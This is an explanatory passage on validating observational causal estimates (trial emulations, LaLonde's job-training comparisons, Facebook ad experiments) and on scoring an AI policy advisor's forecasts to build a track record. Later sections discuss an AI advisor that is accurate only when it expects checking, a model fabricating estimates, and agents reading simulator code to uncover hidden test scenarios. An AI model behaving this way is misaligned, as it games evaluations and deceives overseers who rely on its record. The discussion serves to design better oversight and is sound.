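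The team's real example, presented in April 2026, concerns semaglutide, a diabetes drug that patients can inject or swallow. The researchers benchmarked their method against SUSTAIN-6, a trial of the injected form, then applied it to the tablets and compared the result with a completed trial, PIONEER 6. They analysed the benchmark in two standard ways, by weighting patients and by matching them. The scaled divergence was +0.10 with weighting and −0.12 with matching. With matching, the database study had slightly exaggerated the benefit of the injections, so the correction reduced the estimated benefit of the tablets. This was the wrong direction, because the database study had understated the benefit of the tablets. The errors were small, and the corrected intervals were wide enough to allow for them.

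A benchmark can also show which outcomes a database should not be used to estimate. In *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes*, Krüger, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2025) also copied the SUSTAIN-6 trial. For heart attack, stroke or death combined, the database ratio of 0.68 was close to the trial's 0.74. For death alone, the database ratio was 0.58 (0.48 to 0.71), while the trial's was 1.05 (0.74 to 1.50). Krüger and colleagues suspected residual confounding and dropped death from the combined outcome when they extended the semaglutide comparison to a wider population. The combined result alone would not have revealed the problem. The hospital drug's outcome is death, so a benchmark on heart attacks or strokes would not be enough.

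Wang, Russo and colleagues have a lenient rule for abandoning a benchmark, stopping only if the first copy of the trial fails all three measures of agreement. SAVOR-TIMI would have passed, because the published results count it as agreeing on significance. Wang, Russo and colleagues also let the analyst revise the design after seeing the first divergence. This can correct real mistakes, but it can also fit the design to the one trial's known result. *TrialCalibre* (2026) proposes automating the whole procedure, and an automated system could try many more designs than a person would. The overseer can ask for the design to be tested against a second completed trial that nobody used while choosing it.

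The procedure's main assumption is that the divergence in the new study resembles the one in the old study. The team calls this an "untestable assumption" in its slides. Even a perfect benchmark can't confirm it, because testing it would require the trial that nobody can run. The cause of the divergence in the old study is also often unknown. *Randomized trials and their observational emulations* (2022) shows that a gap may come from differences between people who join trials and people who do not, or from a failure of the emulation, such as unmeasured confounding, and that the data cannot always distinguish the two.

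Some encouraging evidence comes from cases with a second trial. In the Women's Health Initiative, Prentice and colleagues found that the observational results for estrogen alone and for combined hormones had similar remaining bias, so they could use the bias in one to correct the other. But those women came from the same clinics, answered the same questionnaires and took closely related drugs.

The hospital drug could easily be a harder case. Suppose the completed trial enrolled middle-aged patients, few of them frail, and a database study that copied its design got exactly the same result. The advisor now wants to give the drug to people over 80. If doctors withhold it from the frailest of them, a database study of this older group will be biased, and the match among middle-aged patients would not reveal the bias. The overseer should ask doctors who treat both groups whether they use the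 same criteria to decide who gets the drug.

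## How well observational studies in economics have matched experiments

Economists ran this kind of test more than thirty years before RCT-DUPLICATE, with discouraging results. In the mid-1970s the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American programme, gave people with very poor job prospects a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months. The men were former addicts, former offenders and school dropouts. The programme chose at random among qualified applicants, so those who missed out formed a control group. In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, LaLonde (1986) left out the control group and asked what an economist would have concluded without it.

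In 1975, before the training, the 297 trainees earned an average of $3,066 and the 425 controls $3,027 (in 1982 dollars). In 1978, after the training, the trainees earned $5,976 and the controls $5,090, so the programme raised earnings by $886 a year, with a standard error of $476. The controls' earnings had risen by about $2,060 without any training, perhaps because many men had applied after a spell of bad luck. Comparing only the trainees' earnings before and after the programme would have given an estimated effect of $2,910.

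### Survey members in place of the controls

LaLonde took his substitute controls from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). Most of these men had little in common with the trainees. The average age was about 34 for the survey men and about 25 for the trainees. Only 17% of the trainees were married, compared with 87% of the PSID men and 71% of the CPS men. In 1975 the PSID men earned six times as much as the trainees, and the CPS men more than four times as much. LaLonde therefore also tried narrower groups of men who had been out of work or poor.

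| Comparison group | Earnings in 1975 | Plain comparison in 1978 | Adjusted for age, schooling and race | Difference-in-differences | Adjusted for all recorded variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized controls | $3,027 | $886 | $798 | $847 | $662 |
| PSID, all men | $19,056 | −$15,578 | −$8,067 | $425 | −$1,228 |
| PSID, out of work | $2,611 | $697 | −$509 | $242 | $397 |
| CPS, all men | $13,650 | −$8,870 | −$4,416 | $1,714 | −$805 |
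| CPS, out of work and poor | $2,729 | −$1,300 | $224 | −$1,637 | $1,466 |

Every method gave roughly the same answer with the randomized controls, but with the survey members the answer depended on both the method and the comparison group, even when the group's 1975 earnings were close to the trainees'. A more elaborate technique, designed to allow for unrecorded differences between the groups, gave estimates from −$1,333 to $213.

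Some of the difference-in-differences estimates were fairly close to the experimental result, but an economist would have had good reasons to distrust them. The trainees were younger than the survey members and were recovering from a bad spell, so their earnings would probably have grown faster even without the training. Adjusting for age changed the PSID estimate from $425 to −$749.

### When the methods agree

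In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba seemed to have solved the problem by matching trainees to survey members on the propensity score and discarding survey members who resembled no trainee. Their estimates came close to the experimental estimate. As Imbens and Xu recount, Dehejia and Wahba used only men in the experiment whose 1974 earnings were on record, 185 trainees and 260 controls. These men had been poorer and more often unemployed than LaLonde's full sample, and the programme's effect on them was larger, at $1,794. Chou and colleagues used this figure to test whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 would recite a memorized result.

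Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd disputed the result in 2001 and 2005. *The Women of the National Supported Work Demonstration* (Calónico and Smith, 2015) summarises the objection that the success depended on which men were in the sample and on details of the estimation. Dehejia and Wahba defended their conclusion in 2005, and researchers kept using their data to test new methods.

Imbens and Xu reran the analysis with nine methods of adjustment, from ordinary regression to machine learning. With all the PSID men as controls, the estimates for Dehejia and Wahba's trainees ranged from $4 to $2,438. Imbens and Xu then removed trainees and survey members who had no close counterparts in the other group, and recalculated the experimental effect for the trainees who remained. Imbens and Xu give the results in their appendix:

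| Trainees and comparison survey, after trimming | Experimental effect | Range of the nine methods |
|---|---|---|
| Dehejia and Wahba's men, CPS | $1,911 | $1,398 to $2,138 |
| Dehejia and Wahba's men, PSID | $306 | −$2,038 to −$1,429 |
| LaLonde's men, CPS | $802 | −$604 to −$330 |
| LaLonde's men, PSID | $569 | −$4,688 to −$3,153 |

Trimming brought the methods much closer together, but only the estimates in the first row are near the experimental result. In the third row, the nine estimates lie within $274 of one another, but all have the wrong sign and are at least $1,100 below the experimental result. The samples are small, so chance could explain part of that gap. The methods' agreement is not independent confirmation, because all nine used the same men and the same recorded variables and assumed unconfoundedness. An advisor can run nine methods in minutes and truthfully report that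 the result is "robust to the choice of method". This tells the overseer that the choice of method matters little, but not whether the groups were comparable.

A placebo test gave a better warning of bias. Imbens and Xu used earnings in 1975, before the training began, as the outcome. In the trimmed CPS data for Dehejia and Wahba's men, where the main estimates had been close to the experimental result, all nine methods produced a false reduction in 1975 earnings, ranging from $1,231 to $1,689. With the PSID men, the false reduction was $3,456 to $4,229. With the randomized controls, there was no significant effect.

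The failed test does not prove that the main estimates are biased, because those estimates adjust for 1975 earnings and the placebo test cannot. If those earnings were the main confounder, adjusting for them could have removed the bias. Imbens and Xu nevertheless think that the one good match may have given researchers "a false sense of confidence", and in slides from January 2026 they wrote, "Maybe we just got lucky." Without the experiment, nobody could have known whether the data belonged in the first row or the third.

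Placebo tests can also pass when the estimate is badly wrong. For women on welfare, the experiment found that the programme raised earnings by $851. One of LaLonde's comparison groups was 118 women from the PSID survey who had received welfare and were not working in spring 1976. In 1975 they earned $937 on average and the trainees $895, so the groups passed the test. The various methods also agreed, with estimates between $2,915 and $3,145, about three and a half times the experimental result. These estimates were too high because the survey women were earning only $1,602 by 1979, while the randomized controls were earning $3,819.

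One possible flaw is the timing. Calónico and Smith point out that random assignment of the women began in January 1976, so being out of work that spring was already an outcome. They excluded the group from their analysis for this reason. An overseer who asked when each person's eligibility was determined could have raised the same objection without seeing any results.

A method can also estimate the average effect accurately but make large errors about individuals, which matters if the advisor proposes a rule for who should be treated. Using the full CPS data, one method estimated an average effect close to the experiment's $1,794. But its estimates for trainees with particular characteristics ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, while the experiment's ranged from −$236 to $3,817. The method would have excluded more than a quarter of the trainees because it estimated that the programme harmed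 them.

Imbens and Xu contrast these data with a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, which researchers used to study how winning money affects work. Winners and losers differed somewhat, probably because people who buy more tickets win more often and because some people did not answer the survey. But the researchers knew how the lottery chose winners and had six years of earlier earnings for each player. The data also passed the placebo tests. For most policies, researchers know less about who was treated and why.

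### Size of error by study design

LaLonde's approach is now called a within-study comparison. The experiment and the observational study share a treated group, so the gap between their results comes mainly from replacing the randomized control group. *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs* (Zurovac, Cook and colleagues, 2021) combined 39 of these comparisons. It examined three features of the observational studies: whether they measured the outcome before treatment, whether the comparison group came from the same area, and whether they adjusted for at least four kinds of variables, such as demographics and education.

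The average error and its spread both shrank as studies added these features. With all three, the chance that an estimate fell within 0.10 standard deviations of the experimental result was between 59% and 83% in the more cautious of two analyses, and between 86% and 100% in the other. The ranges depend on whether the analysis counts single estimates or averages. In a school study, 0.10 standard deviations is the difference between a pupil at the median and one at the 54th percentile. An error that large could wipe out or double an effect of the same size. The comparison of designs is itself observational, because different studies used different designs.

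Waddington, Villar and Valentine (2022), in *Can Non-Randomised Studies of Interventions Provide Unbiased Effect Estimates?*, reviewed eight comparisons from low- and middle-income countries, most of them about cash transfers. The table gives the average size of the error, ignoring its direction, and the share of the original bias that each design removed.

| Design | Average error, in standard deviations | Bias removed | Estimates |
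|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on data from one point in time | 0.24 | 34% | 10 |
| Matching, all versions | 0.28 | 58% | 177 |
| Matching on the earlier outcome | 0.12 | 56% | 14 |
| Difference-in-differences | 0.14 | 56% | 2 |
| Instrumental variable, appropriate | 0.01 | 95% | 1 |
| Instrumental variable, inappropriate | 0.31 | −92% | 2 |
| Regression discontinuity | 0.05 | 94% | 173 |

Regression discontinuity did best among the designs with more than a handful of estimates. Its advantage is that the analyst knows the cutoff that decided who got the treatment. An earlier review of 15 comparisons, which Waddington and colleagues cite, found an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations, though errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. The design estimates the effect only near the cutoff. When Waddington and colleagues compared its estimates with the experimental effect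 on everyone, the average error rose from 0.05 to 0.09. An advisor therefore needs a further assumption to extend a result from families just below a poverty line to the poorest families.

The instrumental-variable results all come from one study of a lottery for the right to emigrate from Tonga. The inappropriate instrument was the number of relatives a person had in the destination country. Relatives abroad make emigration more likely, but they may also affect income in other ways, and using their number as an instrument nearly doubled the bias. This is very little evidence about instruments in general, but it shows that using a poor instrument can produce a more biased estimate than using none.

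Some of the most accurate results concern schools. Sims, Anders and Zieger tested comparative interrupted time series, which compares how far treated schools and other schools depart from their earlier trends. Across four programmes that randomized trials had already evaluated, the method's bias was 0.01 standard deviations of pupils' scores. Schools keep years of test results, and pupils do not usually choose a programme for themselves. Another review that Waddington and colleagues cite found smaller errors when organisers selected whole groups for treatment than when individuals volunteered.

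### Advertising at Facebook

Facebook has so much data that it is a good test of whether more data can solve the problem. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) compared observational estimates, made using more than 5,000 variables, with the results of 663 large advertising experiments on the platform. In each experiment, Facebook randomly assigned users to a test group, which could see the advertisement, or a control group, which could not. For the observational estimates, the researchers ignored the control group and compared test-group users who saw the advertisement with those who did not, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to do.

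Lift is the percentage by which an advertisement increases an action such as a purchase. In the experiments, the median lift was 28% for early steps such as viewing a page, 19% for middle steps such as putting an item in a basket, and 6% for final steps such as buying. Double machine learning, the better of the two observational methods, was typically off by 115, 107 and 62 percentage points respectively. So an advertisement that really raised purchases by 6% could easily appear to raise them by more than half.

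In the 2022 version of the paper, Gordon and colleagues report that adjusting with double machine learning brought estimates closer to the experimental results than a plain comparison did in about four fifths of cases. The adjusted estimates still differed significantly from the experimental results in about three quarters of cases.

The analysts blame the data more than the methods. Facebook's system holds an auction each time it can show an advertisement, using constantly updated predictions of how each user will respond. The platform does not keep all the information from those auctions, so the analysts' 5,000 variables missed some of what the system used, just as the records in world B missed frailty that doctors could see. An overseer learns less from the number of variables an advisor adjusted for than from asking what information the person or system that assigned the treatment had,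 and how much of it is in the records.

In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023), the same researchers instead used past experiments to predict the effects of new campaigns. They trained a model on campaign features such as the budget and the share of users who clicked. In the April 2026 version, which uses 2,226 experiments, the model's predictions explained 88% of the variation in effects per dollar among campaigns left out of its training data. The usual industry measure, which credits a sale to the last advertisement clicked, explained 19%.

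This approach needs many experiments and stable conditions. The figure was 37% when the model was trained on only 50 experiments. It was 72% for advertisers new to the model, and predicting for a year missing from the training data lowered the figure by about 21 percentage points. A government predicting the effect of a tax reform has far fewer than 50 experiments on similar reforms.

### What policy adds to the problem

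A policy often treats a few large units, such as regions or countries, rather than thousands of separate people. In the earlier example of two regions, the estimated effect of adopting a drug was −2 points. Suppose that local events, such as a bad flu season, shift the change in each region's death rate by an amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The gap between the two changes then has a standard deviation of

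√(1² + 1²) = 1.4 points

so even a useless drug would produce a gap of 2 points or more, in one direction or the other, about one time in six. More patients would not help, because everyone in a region experiences the same local events. Comparing the adopting region with the average of 19 others reduces the chance to about one in twenty. Adding still more regions hardly lowers it further, because the adopting region's own local events remain.

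Effects can also spread from treated to untreated people. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people in a training programme find work, compared with 500 of 1,000 randomized controls. The trial's estimate is 100 extra jobs. But if 60 of those jobs would otherwise have gone to jobseekers outside the trial, the country gains only 40. An observational study could match the trial exactly and still overstate the national benefit by 60 jobs. Calónico and Smith note that the within-study comparison rules out such effects by assuming that each person's outcome doesn't depend on how many others receive the treatment. A good record in these comparisons therefore shows that a design can reproduce a trial's result, but not that the result would hold for a whole country.

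In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships in past data may break down when the government acts on them, because people adapt to the new rules. Suppose a ministry finds that extra money helps schools just below a certain test score, and announces that all such schools will receive it every year. Schools just above the cutoff would then have a reason to let their scores slip. This would weaken the policy and spoil later regression discontinuity studies, because the schools on either side of the cutoff would no longer be alike. People may also react differently to a temporary trial than to a permanent law. Few people would give up a career for an income guarantee that ends after three years, but more might if it lasted for life.

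### Policy claims without an experimental record

Of the 39 comparisons that Zurovac and colleagues combined, 24 were about academic achievement and 9 about job training. Only two were about environmental policy and one about migration, and none of their categories covers interest rates, trade or policing. Such gaps are hard to fill because some programmes are not suited to random assignment. Waddington and colleagues give as examples programmes that are open to everyone and those already under way.

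An overseer can find evidence of how accurate observational studies of tutoring, cash transfers or training tend to be, because experiments have tested similar programmes. No comparable set of experiments exists for a central bank's interest rate, a trade agreement or the reorganisation of a national health service, so nobody knows how often observational estimates of their effects have been right. The same is true of RAND's and the IDA's estimates of the cost of reducing cocaine consumption. If an advisor supports a claim of this kind by citing the good results from schools, those results don't show whether the claim is likely to be accurate, because they come from a different kind of problem.

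Experiments may cover part of a causal claim that they cannot test in full. Suppose the advisor says that a national wage subsidy would create 200,000 jobs. Trials of smaller subsidies might show how often eligible jobseekers find work because of them, but not how many other workers would lose out, or how employers would behave once they expected the subsidy to be permanent. The overseer can ask the advisor to estimate each of these effects separately and to give a range for those that no experiment has tested. If experiments support 200,000 placements but between a quarter and three quarters of them might displace other workers, the policy would create between 50,000 and 150,000 jobs, before counting any change in employers' behaviour.

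## Building a track record for the AI advisor itself

The success rates of trial emulation and regression discontinuity mostly measure how well these methods work when experienced researchers use them. An AI advisor might apply the same methods badly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fabricated estimates when used on its own but usually recovered the true effect within the Netflix workflow. The overseer therefore needs a track record for the whole advisor, meaning a particular model version with its prompt, tools and data.

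The track record should come from the same kind of task as the advice. If the advisor analyses hospital records, the overseer can have it analyse records on drugs whose trials have not yet reported. The RCT-DUPLICATE team did this kind of analysis for seven trials. If the advisor relies on general knowledge, it can forecast a trial's result from the trial's published plan. Such forecasts take little effort, so researchers have collected thousands of them, but they don't show whether the advisor can handle confounded data.

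### Committing to a forecast

Public registries list planned trials along with their treatments, participants and outcomes. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one to run a forecasting contest four times a year. Entrants submit predictions about drug trials before a three-month window opens. Software then looks for trials whose results first became public during the window, and only those count. The search is difficult because results often appear early in press releases or conference posters. People checked 50 of the trials the software accepted and found earlier results for only one, in a blurry photograph of a poster that the lead investigator had shared on LinkedIn.

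An overseer can keep a similar log. Suppose a trial of another drug will report in six months. The advisor gives an 80% probability that the death rate will be lower with the drug, a best estimate of 2 fewer deaths per 100 patients, and a 90% interval from 5 fewer to 1 more. The overseer records these numbers with the date, the model version and the prompt.

For the direction, the overseer can use the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the trial finds fewer deaths with the drug, the advisor scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If not, it scores 0.64.

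The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually consider right. Suppose that probability is 70% and the advisor reports r instead. Its expected score is

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)²

Suppose the advisor believes a prediction has a 70% chance of coming true, and the overseer scores it by the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome (1 if the prediction comes true, 0 if not), with lower scores being better. The advisor's expected score is lowest, at 0.21, when it states 0.7, and rises to 0.30 if it claims certainty. If the overseer used the absolute difference instead, the expected score would be 0.42 for the honest answer and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

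The overseer can score the advisor's estimates of effect size by averaging their squared errors. A proper scoring rule for a 90% interval gives a penalty equal to its width plus 20 times the distance by which it misses the result. The penalty includes width because an advisor scored only on how often its intervals contain the result could make them uselessly wide. If the trial finds no difference, an interval from 3 fewer deaths to 1 fewer gets a penalty of 2 + 20 × 1 = 22, while the advisor's wider interval gets 6.

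A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. Someone who gives every drug the average success rate can be calibrated but lack discrimination, the ability to tell good drugs from bad ones. A forecaster can also have some discrimination but be poorly calibrated. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 ranked hypotheses better than chance after seeing evidence, but their probabilities were so badly calibrated that their Brier scores were worse than those of a constant 50% forecast. With a long enough log, an overseer can correct for an advisor's poor calibration but not for a lack of discrimination.

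### Forecasts of social and economic experiments

In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects (0.85 in an earlier version of the study) and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, which does not lower the correlation. It was also less accurate on a second set of 15 very large studies, though it still matched pooled expert forecasts.

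In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), Vivalt gave newer models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomized, whose results appeared after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts about 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, and its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The 80% intervals contained between 75% and 83% of results for five of the six models and 65% for the oldest, GPT-5.1. The models gave wider intervals for effects that proved harder to predict.

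These results give an overseer a reason to take such a model's forecast seriously when no trial exists. However, Vivalt could use only studies with detailed plans and results that closely matched those plans, and notes that such studies may be the easiest to forecast.

A model that imitates people convincingly may still be poor at predicting how an intervention affects them. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this with a climate experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three old models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, predicted each person's answers with an average error of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about the same as ordinary regression's 23 to 24. But the language models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions'.

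When Li and Ji added examples from similar respondents to the prompt, the simulated answers became more accurate, but the error in the estimated treatment effect rose in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, it rose from 8 to 44 points. One reason may be that the models overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's original simulation. An advisor's success at reproducing a national survey therefore doesn't show that it can predict a policy's effects.

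*Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (Nakajima, 2026) gives a smaller example from a game in which players choose whether to cooperate. A panel of 16 simulated people, all run on GPT-4.1, met the target for average cooperation in three of four conditions. But the change in cooperation when the game was more likely to continue had an interval of about −0.17 to +0.33, so passing the check provided little evidence about that effect.

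### Credit for base rates

Most interventions have small effects, so an advisor can look accurate by predicting effects near zero. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed 156 of the GPT-4 predictions. They counted a prediction as matching if the 90% interval for its error lay within 0.20 standard deviations of zero. GPT-4 matched 58 of the experimental results, but predicting exactly zero for every intervention matched 72. The zero prediction also matched 42 of the 58 results that GPT-4 matched.

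GPT-4 had some skill. It matched 16 results that the zero forecast missed, whereas a simulator that didn't respond to the treatments would have matched between one and two of them. Its main fault was predicting effects that were too large. Shao and colleagues scaled down its predictions using the other studies in the archive, which increased the reduction in squared error relative to the zero forecast from 10% to 66%. With a track record, the overseer can likewise shrink the advisor's next estimate by the amount that past ones were too large.

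Noisy experiments can also make a weak forecaster look good. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulated 67 marketing experiments at a large online retailer and predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 70% of them. Always predicting a positive effect would have been right in 57%, and repeating an experiment would have given the same direction as the original only about 69% of the time. Such a test can hardly distinguish a good forecaster from a poor one, so an overseer should favour experiments large enough to give clear results.

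For drug trials, Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, asked whether the forecasts depend on the drug at all. The study, from November 2026, collected 9,996 comparisons of a treated and a control group from 7,207 registered trials. Its main test used 878 comparisons with yes-or-no outcomes, from trials that posted results in 2023 or later. Each system predicted the difference between the groups twice, once from the full trial description and once with everything that identified the treatment removed. The skill that comes from knowing the treatment is

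skill = 1 − (mean squared error with the treatment shown) / (mean squared error with it hidden)

The middle columns of the table give the share of squared error that each system removed, compared with always predicting the average effect in earlier trials.

| System | Treatment hidden | Treatment shown | Skill from knowing the treatment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional program trained on earlier trials | 30% | 21% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
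| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |

All four systems beat the average, but the conventional program did better without being given the drug's identity. Claude Sonnet 5 did use the drug's identity, since its prediction changed sign in 86% of cases when Koyun swapped the descriptions of the two groups. But most of its accuracy came from the disease, the outcome and the type of control group. An overseer who saw only the 57% would have greatly overestimated the model's knowledge of drugs.

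The skill figures may be too low, because the rest of the description often reveals the treatment. Claude Haiku 4.5 could guess the hidden drug's class 45% of the time. The figures may also be too high, because the models might have read the trials' results in training. Koyun could test this only for Llama, on 217 comparisons from trials completed after its training data ended. Llama's skill on those comparisons was 0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12, which is too wide to show whether having read the results inflated the figures.

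Claude Sonnet 5 was also overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained the result only 70% of the time. An advisor whose predictions about the drug are informative but overconfident could easily persuade an overseer to act too soon.

### Remembered results and retired models

A common way to check whether a model has memorized results is to compare its scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, which the models could not have memorized. Four still did better on the earlier of these events, a pattern that would count as a sign of memorization under this check. Models legitimately know more about the period just after their cutoff than about later ones, and scores alone are not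 enough to distinguish this knowledge from memorization.

Even a faint memory of the outcome distorts the score. Suppose a model with no such memory gives a drug a 60% chance of working, and the drug works. The forecast's Brier score, which measures error, is 0.16. If a half-remembered news report raises the forecast to 80%, the score falls to 0.04. Zhang and Stadie estimate the distortion by looking for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff, or by comparing the model with a similar one whose training data ended earlier.

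An overseer can avoid the problem by counting only results that became public after the model's release. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a model may know of some events after its stated cutoff. Web search can also reveal the answers to questions about the past, because search engines often misdate pages and a search restricted to earlier dates can still return later ones.

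Waiting for new results brings a different problem, because developers replace their models every few months. The newest model Vivalt tested, GPT-6 Astra, had 21 eligible papers, while older models had up to 36. Koyun found no comparison in the main test that certainly postdated Claude Sonnet 5's training. If a trial takes five years, developers will have replaced the model several times before the results are out.

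An overseer could keep using the old version until its record is long enough, but would then miss any improvement in newer ones. Alternatively, the overseer could have both versions forecast the same new trials for a while. If the new version does at least as well, the old record gives it some indirect support. The overseer cannot simply apply the old record to the new version, because even changing the prompt multiplied Claude 3 Haiku's error by five.

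### What thirty successes prove

Suppose the advisor recommends 30 drugs and trials later show that all 30 work. If each recommendation has a probability f of being wrong, the chance of no failures is (1 − f)³⁰. The highest failure rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − f)³⁰ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

The advisor could therefore be wrong nearly one time in ten. A single failure in the 30 would raise the upper limit on its error rate to about 15%. The overseer would need about 300 successes in a row to bring that limit down to 1%.

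The calculation also assumes that the 30 cases are independent. If an advisor correctly predicts ten outcomes of one trial, the same lucky guess about the drug may explain all ten, so they shouldn't count as ten separate successes. A perfect record can also result from selection. If a company tests 20 advisors that each fail 10% of the time, there is a 58% chance that at least one gets through 30 cases without a failure. The company could then truthfully advertise that advisor's perfect record, so the overseer should ask how many advisors the company tested.

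Above all, the 9.5% limit applies only to new questions that resemble the old ones, as they would if all the questions came at random from the same pool.

### Questions that nobody will check

Claims that a trial can test tend to concern common outcomes that appear within a few years, in patients who agree to take part. They also tend to resemble claims that have already been tested. Koyun suggests that language models get their skill from published knowledge of drug classes. If so, the advisor may do worst on claims for which no similar trial has ever been possible.

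An advisor's overall success rate can hide weaker performance on some kinds of claims. Suppose the advisor is right about 79 of 80 drugs in well-studied classes and 16 of 20 drugs in other classes, for an overall success rate of 95%. If the hospital drug belongs to a new class, the relevant success rate is 80%, based on only 20 cases. The overseer should therefore break down the record by whatever separates the testable claims from the one at hand, such as the length of follow-up or the age of the patients.

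Some evidence suggests that skill does not transfer well. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that GPT-4's forecasts, which were good for survey experiments, correlated only weakly with the results of field experiments. In the study of scientific evidence that included GPT-5.6 Sol, calibration carried over from one domain to another but discrimination did not. An advisor may therefore remain suitably cautious on unfamiliar questions but be unable to tell which claims are true.

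The advisor might also treat the two kinds of question differently. One advisor could be right about 95% of all claims, while another is right about 95% of the claims that somebody will check and half of the rest. They would have the same track record, and more checked cases would not distinguish them, just as more patients would not distinguish world A from world B.

The second advisor need not be deceiving anyone deliberately. Developers can reward correct answers in training only when they know the correct answer. On other questions, the reward may depend on whether people like the answer, which favours persuasive advice. If a model learned to get its recommendations adopted, being accurate whenever it expected a check would help it do so by protecting its record.

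AI agents can already exploit clues about how they are being tested. In *CausalGame* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues had 30 models design drones for a simulated mission in which hidden factors determined which drones survived. Some agents examined the simulator's software and found an identifier that revealed the hidden scenario. This raised drone survival by an average of 18.5 percentage points in the affected trials, before the researchers fixed the flaw. The episode shows that a test can leak information its designers meant to hide, though it doesn't show that a model would give worse advice when unobserved.

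### Hidden tests and automated benchmarks

One remedy is to hide the test questions among ordinary requests. Drug companies and regulators often know a trial's result before the public does, and could share it with the overseer in confidence. Suppose the overseer sends the advisor 300 requests in the same format and secretly picks 30 at random to check. If the advisor makes no errors in those 30 and could not tell which they were, the limit of 9.5% applies to the other 270 too.

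Hiding which requests will be tested works only for requests that the overseer could have picked for a trial. An advisor asked about a national interest rate can infer from the subject alone that no trial will follow. Hidden questions also become less useful once their results are public, because later models may learn the results in training.

The overseer can check more of the advisor's claims by paying to test some that seem untestable. Many of these, such as claims about the effect of infants' sleeping position, are testable but expensive to test. If the overseer commits to funding trials for a few of them, chosen at random, every such claim the advisor makes has a chance of being checked. This doesn't help with claims that no amount of money could test.

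Automation could reduce the work of checking. *TrialCalibre* would have AI agents run the whole benchmark-expand-calibrate procedure, starting with the search for a suitable completed trial. In its example, a user asks how four classes of blood-pressure drug compare. No trial has compared all four, so the agents would start from ONTARGET, a trial that compared drugs from two of the classes. The system is only a design and has no results so far.

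An AI agent would also judge from the medical literature whether the error in the first study is likely to carry over to the new question. It would learn from experts' ratings of its decisions, so it could come to agree with the experts while both are wrong. Memory also becomes a problem again when the benchmark is a completed trial. ONTARGET reported in 2008, so the agent's training data probably includes the result, and the agent could choose an analysis that reproduces it.

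As another safeguard, the advisor can decline questions it is likely to get wrong. In Koyun's test, the quarter of forecasts with the narrowest intervals had an average error of 4 percentage points, compared with 10 for all forecasts. However, guarantees based on past performance weakened over time. Koyun set a threshold for the conventional program that should have kept its average error at 10 points, but the error on the later trials was 11.3. Questions that no trial can answer differ from older drug trials much more than newer drug trials do.

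For the hospital drug, the most relevant track record would come from the same advisor estimating the effects of other drugs that doctors withhold from frail patients. It would use the same hospital's records, and every estimate would be on file before the trials of those drugs reported results.
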